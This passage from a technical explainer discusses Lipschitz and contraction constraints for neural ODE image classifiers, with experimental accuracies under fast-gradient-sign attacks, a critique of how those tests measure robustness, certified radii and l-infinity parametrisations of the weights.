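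$$F = \frac12\sum_{\lambda_i > \delta}(\lambda_i - \delta)^2.$$

The sum includes every eigenvalue above the target, not just the largest. Apart from the factor $\varepsilon$, the gradient of $F$ with respect to $E$ is

$$G = \sum_{\lambda_i > \delta}(\lambda_i - \delta)\,(Dx_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

Each step moves $E$ along $-G$ and rescales it to norm 1. The loop stops when $E$ is a multiple of $G$, since no small change of direction then lowers $F$.

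The outer loop adjusts $\varepsilon$ until $F$ reaches 0. The derivative of the minimised $F$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $-\|G\|_F$, which the inner loop has already computed, so Newton's method needs little extra work. But $F$ is a sum of squares and has a double zero at the solution, so each Newton step only halves the remaining error.

For $R$ with a target of 0, the worst slopes $(0.1, 1)$ and the worst direction $(3, 1)$ from the earlier search give the first direction

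$$E = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{10.9}}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest entry weakens the connection from the first neuron to the second. The first Newton step gives $\varepsilon = 0.227$, a little under half the final value of 0.498. Solving the problem exactly gives

$$\Delta \approx -\begin{pmatrix} 0.17 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Permitted change of $R$ | Smallest Frobenius norm that brings the constant to 0 |
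|---|---|
| multiple of the identity | 1.21 |
| any diagonal matrix | 1.20 |
| any matrix | 0.50 |

De Marinis and colleagues describe the problem as non-convex and say it may have several solutions. For a single layer, however, replacing "equal to $\delta$" with "at most $\delta$" makes the problem convex without changing the minimum. This is because $\mu_2(D(A + \Delta))$ is convex in $\Delta$ for each $D$, so its maximum over $D$ is convex too. The nearest matrix is therefore unique, and the hard part is finding the worst slopes. The argument fails for two layers because the changes to the two weight matrices multiply each other.

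A missed worst case can defeat either procedure. The quick sign update, which wrongly found $R$ contracting, would leave it unchanged.

### The 2024 experiment on MNIST

Guglielmi and colleagues tested the identity shift on a small classifier. An affine layer reduces the 784 pixels to a state of 64 numbers, a one-layer neural ODE evolves this state for a time $T = 1$, and a final layer computes scores for the ten digits. They trained one network normally and another with the shift, each for 70 epochs.

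The attack was the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then changes every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss. The shift lowered accuracy from 97.07% to 96.84% without an attack and raised it from 48.9% to 70.2% under an attack of size 0.05.

They also trained a network of the form $-A^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$, whose flow never increases Euclidean distances. Its accuracy was 93.2% without an attack and 49.7% under attacks of size 0.05, hardly better than the ordinary network. So this property alone does not make a classifier hard to attack.

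The main results used Euler steps of length 0.05. Other step lengths gave these accuracies for the shifted network:

| Euler step | No attack | Attack size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.05 | 96.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 73.6% |
| 0.2 | 96.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.33 | 94.7% | 74.3% |

Guglielmi and colleagues suggest that contraction weakens at a step of about 0.33. At that step, accuracy without an attack drops, but accuracy at attack size 0.05 is the highest in the table. Whether the steps contract depends on the norm of $I + hDA$, which these accuracies don't measure.

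### Four image datasets in 2025

De Marinis and colleagues extended the test to FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). For the two colour datasets, three convolutional layers replace the first affine layer. They correct $A$ once instead of after every gradient step:

1. Train the whole network normally.
2. Compute the nearest matrix to $A$ with the target constant and freeze it.
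3. Train the other parameters again, holding the norms of the layers before the flow at their values from the first run and the norm of the last layer at 1.

The second run roughly doubles the training time.

The table gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under the fast gradient sign method.

| Dataset and attack size | Ordinary training | Identity shift | Smallest diagonal change | Smallest change |
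|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.10 | 97.7%, 14.3% | 91.0%, 56.2% | 97.8%, 57.5% | 97.7%, 61.9% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.05 | 88.2%, 18.0% | 84.0%, 52.2% | 88.4%, 57.6% | 88.4%, 50.5% |
| CIFAR10, 0.005 | 74.6%, 37.5% | 75.1%, 47.9% | 75.9%, 51.4% | 76.2%, 51.5% |
| SVHN, 0.010 | 91.7%, 36.0% | 91.6%, 55.6% | 91.9%, 59.8% | 92.2%, 59.7% |

All three corrections help under attack. De Marinis and colleagues conclude that both of their versions outperform the identity shift, but on FashionMNIST the unrestricted change did worse than the shift at every attack size from 0.02 up. The diagonal version did best there, even though restricting the change to diagonal matrices can only make it larger, so the smallest weight change is not always the most useful. The identity shift scored 91.0% on clean MNIST images, down from 96.8% in 2024, so its results depend heavily on how the rest of the network is trained.

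De Marinis and colleagues also chose $\delta$ separately for each attack size, by cross-validation on attacked images. The accuracies with and without an attack can therefore belong to different networks, and a real defender does not know the attack size in advance. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* gives MNIST accuracies for fixed targets:

| Target $\delta$ | No attack | Size 0.04 | Size 0.08 | Size 0.12 |
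|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 76.1% | 28.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 85.8% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 96.8% | 90.1% | 71.6% | 38.4% |
| −0.4 | 95.7% | 88.9% | 73.2% | 45.8% |
| −2 | 90.3% | 81.0% | 64.9% | 41.8% |

Requiring mild contraction, with $\delta = -0.4$, lowers accuracy without an attack by about two percentage points. Stronger contraction lowers accuracy with and without an attack. A looser target of 2 reduces the bound on the flow by a factor of 14, from 105 to 7.4, but accuracy under an attack of size 0.08 is 28.8%, almost the same as for the ordinary network (28.7%).

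### What accuracy under attack can show

An attack tries one change to each image. Even if the classifier labels the changed image correctly, another change of the same size may cause an error, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst change. The fast gradient sign method is a weak test because it uses the gradient at a single point. The 2025 study added an attack that limits the Euclidean size of the change, but that attack also takes only one step. A projected gradient attack, which recomputes the gradient many times, would be a harder test.

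A gradient attack can also fail on a network that isn't robust if the gradient is a poor guide to damaging perturbations. De Marinis and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Huang and others whose title raises this possibility for stabilised neural ODEs: *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might Be From Obfuscated Gradients*.

The attacks were also small. The largest on CIFAR10 was 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

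The constant $\delta$ describes only the flow, and the layers around the flow can undo its effect. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* proves that if only the flow's Lipschitz constant is limited, networks can still approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, including functions that greatly amplify small changes. This is no longer possible if the outer layers are limited too. For example, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 cannot closely approximate $f(x) = 10x$ on a large region. The 2024 experiment constrained only the flow. The 2025 experiments also fixed the norms of the outer layers, but for the layers before the flow they used whatever norms ordinary training had produced.

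### A certified radius for the whole classifier

Let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ be the weight matrices before and after the flow, and let $g$ be the margin of an image, the difference between its highest and second-highest scores before the softmax. A change of Euclidean length $r$ in the image moves the final state by at most $e^{cT}\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2\,r$. The difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|_2$ times as much. No change shorter than

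$$r = \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|_2\,e^{cT}\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2}$$

can alter the label. For the convolutional networks, the product of the norms of the three layers replaces $\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2$.

An attack that changes each of 784 pixels by 0.1 has Euclidean length 2.8. With $\|W_{\text{out}}\|_2 = 1$ and $c = 0$, an image needs a margin of $3.96\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2$ to be certified against this attack. With the ordinary network's value of $c = 4.65$, it would need a margin of about $414\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2$. The percentage of test images that are correctly labelled and have a sufficient margin would be a certified accuracy, meaning that no attack of this size could reduce the network's accuracy below it.

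The constant $c$ in this formula must be a proven upper bound. The matrix inequalities for the Euclidean constant provide one, but the local searches in both studies do not. For fixed multipliers, these inequalities are also linear in $A$, so semidefinite programming could find the nearest weight matrix that satisfies them.

The certificate must also cover the discretized network that runs in practice. For example, with Euler steps of 0.05, $c = 0$ and $\|A\|_2 = 5$, the general Euclidean step bound gives a factor of 1.83 over the whole flow, while the continuous-time bound gives 1. One can bound the steps more tightly or add the solver's error to the margin requirement.

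### Constraints in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

The $\ell_\infty$ norm avoids the search for the worst slopes. For a target $c \ge 0$, a tanh or ReLU layer needs only $\mu_\infty(A) \le c$, with no change to its activation. If auxiliary variables $z_{ij}$ stand for the absolute values, this condition becomes a set of linear inequalities:

$$a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} z_{ij} \le c, \qquad -z_{ij} \le a_{ij} \le z_{ij}.$$

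The nearest matrix that satisfies these constraints is easy to find because each row can be adjusted separately. Suppose a row's value exceeds the target by $e$. Lowering the diagonal entry by $e/n$ and moving each of the other $n - 1$ entries towards zero by the same amount removes the excess. If no entry would cross zero, this is the smallest possible change, with Euclidean length $e/\sqrt n$, compared with $e$ for lowering the diagonal entry alone. An entry that would cross zero stops there, and the others share the rest of the reduction.

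Training can also enforce the constraint from the start. Jafarpour and colleagues write

$$A = T - \mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_j |t_{1j}|,\ \dots,\ \sum_j |t_{nj}|\Big) + \gamma I,$$

where $T$ is an arbitrary $n \times n$ matrix. The off-diagonal entries of $A$ and $T$ are equal, so the value of row $i$ is

$$a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|a_{ij}| = t_{ii} - |t_{ii}| + \gamma \le \gamma.$$

Every choice of $T$ therefore gives $\mu_\infty(A) \le \gamma$. Conversely, every matrix $A$ with $\mu_\infty(A) \le \gamma$ can be written in this form. One such $T$ has the same off-diagonal entries as $A$, with $t_{ii}$ equal to half the difference between row $i$'s value and $\gamma$. Gradient descent can change $T$ freely, with no check or correction afterwards.

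For $R$ and $\gamma = -1$, the matrix $T$ has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$. If a gradient step raises the 1 to 2, the first row of $A$ becomes $(-3, 2)$. The self-inhibition increases with the connection strength, so the row's value stays at $-3 + 2 = -1$.

The Euclidean counterpart comes from work by Winston and Kolter on implicit networks:

$$A = \gamma I - W^\top W - Z + Z^\top,$$

with arbitrary $W$ and $Z$. It guarantees $\mu_2(A) \le \gamma$ but does not control $\mu_2(DA)$. The earlier example with rows $(-1, 10)$ and $(-10, -1)$ has this form with $\gamma = -1$ and $W = 0$, yet its worst-case constant is 4.52.

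Jafarpour and colleagues trained implicit networks with 100 neurons on MNIST. The constraint $\mu_\infty(A) \le 0.95$ gave an average best accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 97.2% for the stricter $\|A\|_\infty \le 0.95$ and 97.6% for the Euclidean form. An epoch took 9.8 seconds with the $\ell_\infty$ constraint and 9.5 with the Euclidean one. They also added a bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant to the training loss. With a small weight on this term, the bound fell by about two orders of magnitude. These networks are not neural ODEs, so the results do not show how much the constraint would reduce a neural ODE's accuracy.

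Their certificate for a single image carries over directly. No change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can alter the label if

$$2\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|_\infty\,e^{cT}\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_\infty\,\varepsilon < g.$$

Every quantity except the margin comes from row sums, and the formula also applies to Euler steps shorter than the threshold. The first layer may still make the bound loose, because each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ has 784 entries and its absolute row sum can be up to 28 times its Euclidean norm.
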